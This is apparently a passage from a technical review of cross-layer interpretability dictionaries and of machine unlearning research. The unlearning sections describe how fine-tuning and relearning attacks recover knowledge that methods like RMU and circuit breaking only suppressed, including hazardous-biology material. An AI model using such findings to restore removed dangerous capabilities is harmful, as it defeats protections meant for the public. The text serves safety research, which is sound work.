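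Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_{\ell,i}\|$$

The penalty multiplies each activation by the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors.

Summing the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors across layers makes the crosscoder's loss comparable to that of separate SAEs. A more obvious choice would be to join the vectors end to end and take the length of the result, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_{\ell,i}\|^2}$. With that choice, a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 at each of four layers would have a penalty of 2, while four separate SAE latents doing the same job would have a total penalty of 4. The crosscoder's loss could then look better than the SAEs' only because the penalty is smaller when a latent is spread over layers.

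The sum also helps find latents that belong to one layer. A latent with length 1 at one layer and 0.1 at another has a penalty of 1.1 under the sum but only 1.005 under the joined length, so only the sum strongly pushes the 0.1 toward zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) describes the same effect in crosscoders that cover two models instead of several layers.

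They also describe an opposite effect, in which training favours shared latents when there are too few latents for all the features. A latent that both models share incurs twice the sparsity penalty, but it reduces the error in both, so its net benefit also doubles. The remaining latents, which belong to one model, have to respond to a wider range of text to be worth keeping. In real models they were active about ten times as often as shared latents, often on text with no obvious common theme. If this carries over from models to layers, a crosscoder that is too small will exaggerate how many features span several layers.

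The version described so far is acausal, meaning that every latent reads from all the layers and helps rebuild all of them. A latent's activation can therefore depend on layer 15 while the latent helps rebuild layer 3. This is fine for listing features, but such a latent can't represent a step in a computation that runs from early layers to late ones. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps rebuild that layer and all later ones. In a strictly causal crosscoder, each latent helps predict only what the model computes after the point where that latent reads, such as the outputs of that layer's MLP and the later MLPs.

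The causal versions can greatly shorten explanations. If a latent at layer 10 responds to something that a layer-1 latent writes there, a researcher can trace the response directly to layer 1 without passing through a copy at every layer in between. However, the causal versions need a larger dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues found that a weakly causal crosscoder needed three to four times as many latents as an acausal one to perform equally well, although it used training compute slightly more efficiently.

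### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

To find out whether real models have structure that crosses layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. They compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer, using the same sparsity coefficient. They scaled the activations so that each layer counted about equally, and they searched for the best number of latents and training steps for each compute budget.

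With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. But each of its latents takes about 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE latent. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. If both trained on the same amount of text, the crosscoder matched the SAEs' loss with roughly a ninth as many latents.

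The crosscoder did much better by another measure. For a similar reconstruction error, it needed far fewer active latents than the 18 SAEs combined to describe the whole model's activity on one token. Part of this difference comes from the counting method, since a feature present at every layer counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. Still, if the layers had little in common, the crosscoder would have needed about as many active latents as the SAEs combined.

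The layers of this model therefore share a lot of structure, and 18 separate dictionaries describe much of it repeatedly. Researchers could in principle find the duplicates afterwards by grouping SAE latents that are active on the same text, but this is hard in practice, partly because randomness in training makes each SAE divide up the features a little differently. The experiment is a good reason to study layers together, but it is much weaker evidence that layers build features together, because features that persist from one layer to the next would produce the same result.

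In a random sample of 50 latents, most had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones in the layers before and after it. The decline was sometimes abrupt but more often gradual, and many latents had decoder vectors of substantial length at most or all layers. Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting each latent to a window of $K$ neighbouring layers, hoping to get most of the benefit for less compute. The loss improved fairly steadily as $K$ went from 1 to 18. If most features had spanned only three or four layers, the improvement should have levelled off early.

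The latents' directions also change substantially across layers, even where the latent stays strong, though they remain much more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict. One latent lasted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Residual connections alone can't cause this change, because they only carry vectors forward. For a feature written along $\phi$ to point along $\phi'$ at a later layer, some layer in between has to add $\phi' - \phi$.

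A smaller experiment suggests that MLPs make changes of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder that read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, only in the output, and in both. For latents in both, the directions in the stream and in the output were positively but weakly correlated, so the MLP seems to pass on many features along a different direction. The latents found only in the output seemed to result from new computation. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents that each responded to one of these words.

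Drift is better evidence for this view than sparsity, because it implies that later layers write something related to the feature. But it doesn't prove that those layers help compute the feature, since a feature that one layer computes and later layers only rewrite would also drift. Demou and colleagues also found that a typical crosscoder latent's activation depends on only about two layers.

### From features to computations

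A crosscoder on the residual stream shows which features are present, but not how the model computes one from another. For that, Ameisen and colleagues use a strictly causal design, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, the CLT computes

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,z_k$$

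JumpReLU leaves numbers above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) would have only the term with $k=\ell$. In a CLT, a latent that reads at layer 5 has separate decoder vectors for the MLPs of layers 5, 6, 7 and so on, and the latents of layers 1 to 8 jointly predict the output of layer 8's MLP. The loss is

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell\|^2 + \lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_{\ell,i}\|\,z_{\ell,i}\big)$$

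where $w_{\ell,i}$ is all the decoder vectors of one latent joined end to end. The tanh levels off, so the penalty stops growing once a latent is strongly active.

The CLT penalty therefore uses the joined length, with the discount that the crosscoder penalty was designed to avoid. The discount helps the CLT to find features that PLTs miss. In the earlier example, layers 5 and 8 each wrote $\phi$ at strength 0.5, and with $\lambda = 1$ the PLTs for both layers predicted zero. Suppose instead that one CLT latent predicts a write of $w$ at each of $n$ layers that really write $a$. Leaving out the tanh, the loss is

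$$n(a-w)^2 + \lambda\sqrt{n}\,w$$

which is smallest at $w = a - \lambda/(2\sqrt{n})$. With two layers this gives 0.15 at each, so the CLT detects the feature, if only faintly. Adding up the lengths separately would give $a - \lambda/2$, which is zero again, and the CLT would miss the feature just as the PLTs did. (One latent can do this only if both writes depend on something already in the stream when the latent reads it, as they would in parallel branches.) The discount has a drawback, however. A CLT has an incentive to use latents that write to many layers, so finding many of them is weak evidence that the model's own features work this way.

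Ameisen and colleagues use a trained CLT to build what they call a replacement model, in which attention runs as usual but the CLT's predictions replace the output of every MLP. For an 18-layer model, a replacement model built with a CLT of 10 million latents chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They tested only on prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens would not inflate the score.

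This is a good result for a model with none of its original MLPs, but it is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add back the CLT's error at every token and layer, so the output matches the original exactly. Fixing the weights and factors also makes the input to each latent a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and the errors.

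An attribution graph draws those contributions as arrows. The arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_\ell\, e_t$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and $J_\ell$ describes how the residual connections and the fixed attention link where $s$ writes in layer $\ell$ to where $t$ reads. The sum runs over every layer from the one where $s$ reads to the one just before $t$, so a single arrow can combine writes from many layers. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

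One of the graphs covers the kind of fact that researchers study with causal tracing. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. One path in the graph starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general. Another starts from the name and promotes basketball while suppressing football. Ablating the main group of latents on either path greatly reduced the model's preference for "basketball" but affected the other path's group much less.

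Ameisen and colleagues found a complicated mixture of latents at the token "Jordan", where the ROME work would place the recall. It included latents for "Michael", a layer-1 latent that already responded to the full name, latents for other celebrities, and some that also responded to unrelated things. This looks more like many partial contributions than one stored record, although a dictionary can also split a single feature into several latents.

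### Chains of repeated features

The clearest case of one latent replacing many comes from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". In the graph built from PLTs, one path had seven steps, all through Copenhagen latents. In the CLT's graph, Copenhagen latents at layer 1 replaced the whole path.

Later layers may have to keep rewriting a feature to amplify it and keep it readable, even though the residual stream carries it forward. Ameisen and colleagues point to normalisation as the reason. In their 18-layer model, as in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, the length of the stream's vector grows roughly exponentially with depth, and each layer divides the vector by its length before reading it. If the length grew by 10% per layer, a feature written once at layer 1 would have only a fifth of its original weight by layer 18.

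Ameisen and colleagues count such amplification as the most extreme case of cross-layer superposition, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had treated it as an alternative explanation. Ameisen and colleagues use the term more broadly than usual, because each layer in a chain of amplifiers reads what earlier layers wrote. So the Copenhagen chain is good evidence that several layers write the same feature, but it doesn't show that they act in parallel.

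The table compares the two kinds of dictionary, each with 10 million latents, on example graphs from the 18-layer model. The path lengths are for a prompt about capital cities, and the scores are for one about telephone interviews with patent examiners.

| Measure | CLT | PLTs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

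The completeness score is the share of incoming arrows that start from latents or tokens rather than errors, with arrows into more influential latents counting for more. The replacement score is the share of whole paths from the prompt to the answer that avoid errors. The CLT scores slightly higher on completeness and much higher on replacement.

Shorter paths could explain most of the difference. If each step avoids an error 80% of the time, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them all about 60% of the time. If each step avoids an error 78% of the time, a path of 3.7 steps does so about 40% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the lengths and scores come from different prompts, but the results are close to the measured 0.61 and 0.37. The CLT's advantage on this prompt may come mostly from skipping repeated steps, and less from finding better features.

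CLTs also did better than PLTs on average across the test prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two using the same amount of training compute, CLTs were better on some measures and about equal on others. It is still uncertain whether the model itself takes the shortcuts that appear in a CLT's graph.

CLTs can connect distant layers, but they can also show that a function is concentrated in a few. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small language models on five languages, then trained a CLT for each model. In the 12-layer models, latents in the middle layers tended to respond to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. Intervening on a small set of latents in the final layers could suppress one language in the output and substitute another. Language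 choice therefore seems to depend heavily on a few layers, although the latents there rely on information from much earlier ones.

### The cost of training

CLTs take a lot of compute to train because each latent needs a decoder vector for every later layer. With the same number of latents, a CLT for a model with $L$ layers has about $L/2$ times as many decoder weights as a set of PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million latents on the 9B model. Few groups outside Anthropic have published work with CLTs.

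Two projects from 2026 make CLTs easier to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open-source library that divides the latents among several processors, so no single processor has to hold the whole dictionary. The library also compresses the language model's stored activations, which cut the storage for one training run from about 20 terabytes to 4. They used it to train a CLT with about a million latents on Llama 3.2 1B, which took 17 hours on eight H100s.

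Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, replaced the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For each token, their method keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents across all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B and sets the rest to zero. A latent's score is its activation times the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Since the number of active latents is known in advance, the decoder can skip the others, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

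The new CLT left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 active latents per token. A version with exactly ten latents per layer left 27.6% unexplained, so allowing latents to move between layers helped only a little.

Layer 16 received about 14 latents per token and layer 36 fewer than one. Much of the prediction of the last layers' outputs came from latents that read at earlier layers, as would happen if the last layers mostly continued what earlier ones had begun. This fits the many-layers view. But the reconstruction of the last nine layers was slightly worse than when each had ten latents, so the earlier latents did not completely replace the missing ones.

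### Predictions for single-layer edits

When Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs, they changed a latent's output over a range of layers, because an arrow often combines writes at several layers and a change at one layer would affect only part of it. Even then, setting latents to zero often did too little, and they had to use negative multiples of the usual activations to change the model's answer. The same was true of the biology latent that Farrell and colleagues studied in Gemma 2B.

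Those experiments changed activations while the model ran, whereas unlearning usually changes weights. The same problem should still arise if several layers build a feature together. As in the example of layers 5 and 8, an edit to one layer could make the model fail every test while leaving the other layers' contributions to the feature in place. A little fine-tuning should then bring the ability back.

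Amplification by later layers would make a removed feature easier to restore. Suppose layer 5 writes a feature, three later layers each increase its strength by half, and the layer that uses it needs a strength of 0.8. Removing the feature from layer 5 leaves the later layers nothing to amplify, but their weights can still multiply any trace of it by about 3.4. Fine-tuning would therefore need to restore a write of only 0.24, compared with 0.8 without amplification.

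On either account, an edit to every layer that writes the feature should last longer than an edit to the best single layer, even if both reduce the test score equally. The many-layers view differs most on this point from the view that knowledge sits in a narrow band of layers, which predicts that widening the edit only adds damage. It would count against the many-layers view if careful single-layer edits resisted relearning just as well as wider ones. The view would also lose much of its support if most of the features found with joint dictionaries were written by one layer and only carried forward by the rest.

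## The view that lasting removal depends on training, not on location

Many researchers who test unlearning methods argue that changing a trained model mostly suppresses knowledge, whichever layers the change affects. They therefore doubt the first two views, which differ on which layers to edit but share the assumption that editing the right ones would remove the knowledge. These researchers think lasting removal depends more on whether the knowledge ever entered the weights and how much training has gone into replacing it.

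One reason to expect this is that unlearning usually trains a model to change its outputs or activations, which a small change to the weights can achieve. In the earlier example, the feature has a strength of 1.0 and layer 12 needs to read at least 0.8. If training lowers the reading to 0.79 and stops there, the model fails every question about the fact, but most of the feature remains. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who call what fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" on top of capabilities that are still there.

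### Recovering facts by training on other facts

If a relearning test uses the forgotten material, it may simply teach the model that material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if the two have no mutual information:

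$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can directly measure how much unlearned information remains in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They unlearn five groups of 157 facts, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help with guessing the others. They then retrain the model on four of the groups and test it on the fifth. This retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold the facts without teaching the model the fifth group. To check that it doesn't teach these facts, they also retrain a model that has never seen one of their datasets, which pairs made-up people with birth years. Its accuracy on the fifth group reaches at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

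The three methods tested on Llama 3 8B were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forgotten text while lowering it on other text. Each was set to reduce accuracy on material to keep by at most 5%. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate after retraining as the original model was after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this ratio a little. If the original scored 75%, for example, 88% of that would be 66%, which is still most of the way (82%) from guessing to the original score. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, the forgotten facts were still easy to recover.

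The made-up birthdays, which the model had learned in a short fine-tuning run, were easier to remove. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, so the model's accuracy was below 35%, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the birthdays. Many unlearning benchmarks test the removal of made-up facts that a model has been taught, so their results may overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from pretraining.

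In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays to keep was 82%. The weights that had learned the facts hadn't changed, and retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. This confirms that the test can detect suppression, but it also fits the view that location matters, since the edit was in the wrong half of the model.

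Deeb and Roger expect the test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer, because uncovering some facts would then not uncover the rest. High recovery is good evidence that a method only suppressed the facts, but low recovery is weaker evidence that it removed them.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied how forgetting that further training can reverse differs from forgetting that it can't. In one experiment, they gave the model Yi 6B a sequence of 100 unlearning requests, using gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned it briefly on all the forgotten material. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how far the average activations had moved after unlearning, measured along the original model's two main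 directions of variation and averaged over the layers.

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned | Shift in activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 78.9 | – | 65.5 | – | 0 |
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 |

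The recovery on the forget set could partly be new learning, because the model was training on that material. The retain set is more informative because none of it was in the relearning data. Its accuracy still rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so the model must have kept most of what it seemed to have lost. At the highest learning rate, accuracy didn't recover, but by then the whole model had collapsed.

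Xu and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified network of $L$ layers, in which unlearning adds a change $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of each layer. The effect on the output is roughly

$$\sum_i W_L\cdots E_i\cdots W_1x \;+\; \sum_{i<j} W_L\cdots E_j\cdots E_i\cdots W_1x \;+\;\cdots$$

If the changes are small or confined to a few layers, the first sum dominates, so a small change near the output can ruin the model's accuracy while leaving the earlier features intact. Large changes in many layers also interact through the second and later sums, and the activations move too far for brief training to restore them. This is more an intuition than a proof, but it suggests that irreversible forgetting needs a change that is both large and widespread.

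They did find one case of lasting forgetting that left the model usable, with WAGLE, a method that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten data. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Training on unrelated text was also a weak attack, because it used none of the forgotten material. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

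Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, looked for surviving features without retraining anything. They applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers and used sparse autoencoders to find latents specific to the forgotten class. They then moved those latents in the unlearned model towards their original values:

$$\hat{z}_j = z_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(z_j^{\text{orig}} - z_j^{\text{unl}})$$

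With $\alpha = 10$, a model trained on random labels to unlearn birds went from 0% to 100% accuracy on birds, whether the change was made at layer 8, 9 or 10. Most of the other methods were also reversible at one or more layers.

However, the same was true of a classifier that Jang and colleagues had retrained without birds, starting from a model pretrained on a large image collection. Restoring the latents at layer 9 took it from 0% to 99.6%. They conclude that features from pretraining had survived, which is plausible. But moving a latent ten times the distance to its original value may also supply the missing information, and the test would then find suppression almost everywhere. With a method that resets whole layers, the result stayed at 0%, either because the features were gone or only because the later layers could no longer use them.

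Some methods applied after training do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested a method that targets minor components of a model's activations. Adding this method to unlearning training left less to recover on Deeb and Roger's test, even when the models trained with and without it had forgotten equally well beforehand. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models so that a classifier attached to the last layer could not distinguish toxic continuations from harmless ones. The models resisted fine-tuning on ten toxic examples or a thousand harmless ones. The training signal came from the last layer but changed weights deep in the model, so the layer where a method applies its loss may not show which layers it edits. This result is limited as evidence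 about removing knowledge, because toxicity is more a tendency than a body of facts and fine-tuning on ten examples is a mild attack.

### How far the weights move, and which ones

If small changes are easy to reverse, larger ones should last longer. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network that had never seen them classified about half of them correctly, and further training on the other pictures didn't change that. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%, but the same further training then raised it to nearly 100%, without using a single forgotten picture. This leaves little doubt that the knowledge had survived, unlike the test with handwritten digits, in which a network that had never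 seen the digit learned it almost as quickly.

The methods that resisted relearning best had generally moved the weights furthest, as measured by the distance $\|\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}\|_2$. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built methods to increase this distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the pictures to keep. Another includes the distance in the training objective. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods but lowered accuracy on new pictures.

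They also mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For methods that were easy to reverse, accuracy stayed high at every proportion, but it dropped sharply between the original and the retrained network. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) also concludes from such paths between models that most approximate methods work differently from retraining. But a drop in accuracy along the path doesn't guarantee resistance. Siddiqui and colleagues designed one method to create such a drop, and it did, but the weights stayed fairly close to the original and the method resisted less well than the other two.

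These results support the training view, but they don't separate the effect of distance from the effect of location, because adding noise to every weight is a large change that also affects every layer. Siddiqui and colleagues leave for future work the question of which layers matter most for resistance.

In language models, distance alone turns out to be a poor guide. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that fine-tuning can move a weight only if the training data activates its input. In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the factor $x_j$. If $x_j$ is active on forgotten text and silent on everything else, training on other text can't undo a change to that weight. They score how important each weight is to the forgotten material by

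$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{forget}}}{x_j^{\text{retain}}+\epsilon}$$

where the two values of $x_j$ measure how active the input is on each kind of text and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. A second score, $R_{ij}$, swaps the two. Their predictor measures how closely the squared weight changes follow the pattern of $F$, minus how closely they follow $R$.

Across 30 unlearned versions of two Llama models, this predictor had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge that returned, compared with −0.36 for distance. (A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery.) Without the versions made by the paper's own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The models had learned the facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove.

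Their own method sets the weights that matter most to the material being removed to zero. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after fine-tuning on other text. With RMU, accuracy fell to 47.9%, then rose to 55.2% after fine-tuning. The pruned model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, so the method also damaged a good deal of other knowledge.

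This result weakens the claim that location is secondary. It seems to matter a lot which weights an edit changes, but the relevant weights may be scattered through many layers, in which case choosing a layer would be a crude way to find them.

Removing knowledge completely does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a model that has never seen a dataset but can recover it in one training step. Even a model that perfectly meets Deeb and Roger's definition could therefore relearn quickly. A developer who wants to keep an ability from people who can fine-tune the model has to consider both whether the knowledge is gone and how quickly it can return.

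### Keeping the knowledge out

The most direct way to avoid these problems is never to teach the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. The filter first searched each document for terms from a list and accepted the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two. A small classifier then screened the rest and rejected those it labeled hazardous. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

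The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models but quickly undid circuit breaking, even though circuit breaking had acted on six layers spread through the model.

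The ideal reference for unlearning is a model trained without the data, and a filtered model is close to that. The gap between it and the circuit-breaking model therefore roughly measures how much knowledge circuit breaking had suppressed rather than removed. The resistance to fine-tuning still has limits. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, and that getting good training data may be the bigger obstacle. For example, the WMDP data and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

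Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who later finds another dangerous subject would have to train the model again. It doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt, either. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract next to each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given relevant text.

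Gradient routing keeps the material in training but controls which weights learn it. For each piece of training text, *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies the gradients in different parts of the network by chosen numbers, usually 0 or 1. A developer could let text about viruses update only a reserved set of neurons in each layer, and delete those neurons after training. One training run could then produce a model with the knowledge and another without it. Location still matters in this approach, but the developer chooses it before training instead of looking for it afterwards. Reserving neurons in every layer would suit features that several layers build jointly. The method's weakness is that any virus text the developer fails to label can still update the rest of the network.

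A developer can suppress knowledge in a trained model through ordinary unlearning, then use distillation to train a fresh model to imitate its outputs. If the suppressed knowledge never affects those outputs, the fresh model cannot learn it, so the knowledge is absent rather than merely suppressed. The developer does not need to know which layers held it. O'Brien and colleagues cite a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025) that combined distillation with filtered data and led to similar conclusions about resistance. It tested only up to 500 million parameters and 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about large models. Distillation also requires training a second model, though not necessarily on the original data.

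A developer who has kept a copy of the model from before it learned the material can use a method that takes less compute. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used the earlier copy's predictions on the text to be forgotten as a target for the current model. The resulting model was about twice as close to a retrained model as those produced by gradient ascent and NPO. This method won't help with knowledge that a model picked up throughout pretraining, because any earlier copy good enough to use would also have that knowledge.

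There may be no general way to reproduce the result of retraining with much less computation. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) analyses a simple network that, when retrained without a tiny part of the data, learns a feature that the model trained on all the data never had. Gradient ascent could eventually reach the same balance of features as retraining, but in some cases it took almost as long.

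Even removing material from the training data may do little if the target is a general skill. Hacking, for example, probably relies heavily on programming and reasoning, which developers want to keep. A model trained without any text about cyberattacks might still work out much of what that text contains. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge.

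### What the view predicts

If training matters more than location, an edit to one layer and an edit to twenty should be about equally easy to reverse when they have the same objective, the same amount of training and the same effect on general ability. A model fine-tuned in every layer that writes a feature should relearn the removed knowledge much faster than a model that was never trained on the data would learn it. Distilling the edited model into a fresh one should slow relearning far more than choosing better layers to edit would.

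The view would be hard to defend if editing a few well-chosen layers made a model relearn the removed knowledge as slowly as a model trained on filtered data, without seriously damaging its other abilities. It would also count against the view if spreading an edit over more layers made removal last longer when the weights had moved the same total distance. If the view is right, neither editing nor filtering will remove much of a general skill such as hacking unless the developer also gives up some of the abilities that skill depends on.

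## Is a feature found at many layers carried forward or built jointly?

If one layer wrote a feature, it can be removed at that layer, but a jointly built feature has no single source. A feature may be readable at many layers in either case, and also when one layer writes it and later layers amplify it.

### What happens within one prompt

If the stream mostly carries features forward, a feature should appear at some layer and then stay. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) by training a single SAE on the stream's vectors from every layer, with each vector as a separate training example. A latent in this SAE has the same direction at every layer, so if the stream carries a feature forward unchanged, the same latent should stay active from layer to layer.

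Most latents were active at several layers over ten million tokens, but within a single prompt most were active at only one. A latent might be active at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, without staying active from layer 3 to layer 9 on either token.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treated the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ as a distribution over layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{k} z_j(h_{t,k})}$$

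They compared the variance of this distribution on one token with its variance for the same latent over all tokens. If a latent is equally active at layers 3 to 9 on every token, both variances are 4, so the first is 100% of the second. If it is active only at layer 3 on half of the tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half, the variance is 9 over all tokens but zero on any one token, so the ratio is 0%. The measured ratio was roughly 1 to 10%. In a 24-layer model whose latents are spread evenly over the layers, this would mean that a latent's activity on one token typically stays within about two layers of its average layer for that token.

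Finding a latent at many layers across a large body of text is therefore poor evidence that the feature persists. But the results within one prompt don't show that features vanish after a layer or two. A feature may continue in a slightly different direction that activates a different latent. Stronger features may also crowd it out, since this SAE typically allowed only 32 active latents per vector.

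Lawson and colleagues tested for drifting directions with the tuned lens, a learned map that converts each layer's vectors into the form the last layer uses. With the lens, latents stayed active over somewhat more layers on a given token, but the overall pattern was the same. This makes drift less likely to be the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule drift out, because the tuned lens is fitted to the model's final predictions rather than to individual features.

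### How much an earlier layer predicts

Better evidence for carrying forward comes from Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, who fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the stream at one layer to the stream several layers later. Such a map allows directions to change. In Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 9B it explained a large part of the variance in the later layer, and less as the distance between the layers grew. They then trained the later layer's SAE only on what the map had missed:

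$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

These residualized SAEs reconstruct the later layer by adding their own output to the map's prediction from the reconstructed earlier layer. In Pythia, they recovered 78 to 86% of the variance, compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs, but they usually did less harm when their reconstructions replaced the model's own vectors. When vectors were replaced at several layers of Gemma in the same run, the prediction loss rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. In Pythia, residualized SAEs had the same advantage only when the SAEs could use at least 160 latents per vector.

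Ordinary per-layer SAEs therefore seem to use much of their capacity to represent information already present at an earlier layer. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because its reconstruction of layer 18 can also use the latents active at layers 0, 6 and 12.

Later layers may have helped write a feature even when a linear map predicts it well from an earlier layer. In the example where layers 5 and 8 each write half of $\phi$, doubling the strength after layer 5 predicts the strength after layer 8 perfectly. The same map would work equally well if layer 8 amplified what layer 5 had written. High explained variance mainly shows that what the later layers add can mostly be predicted from the earlier layer.

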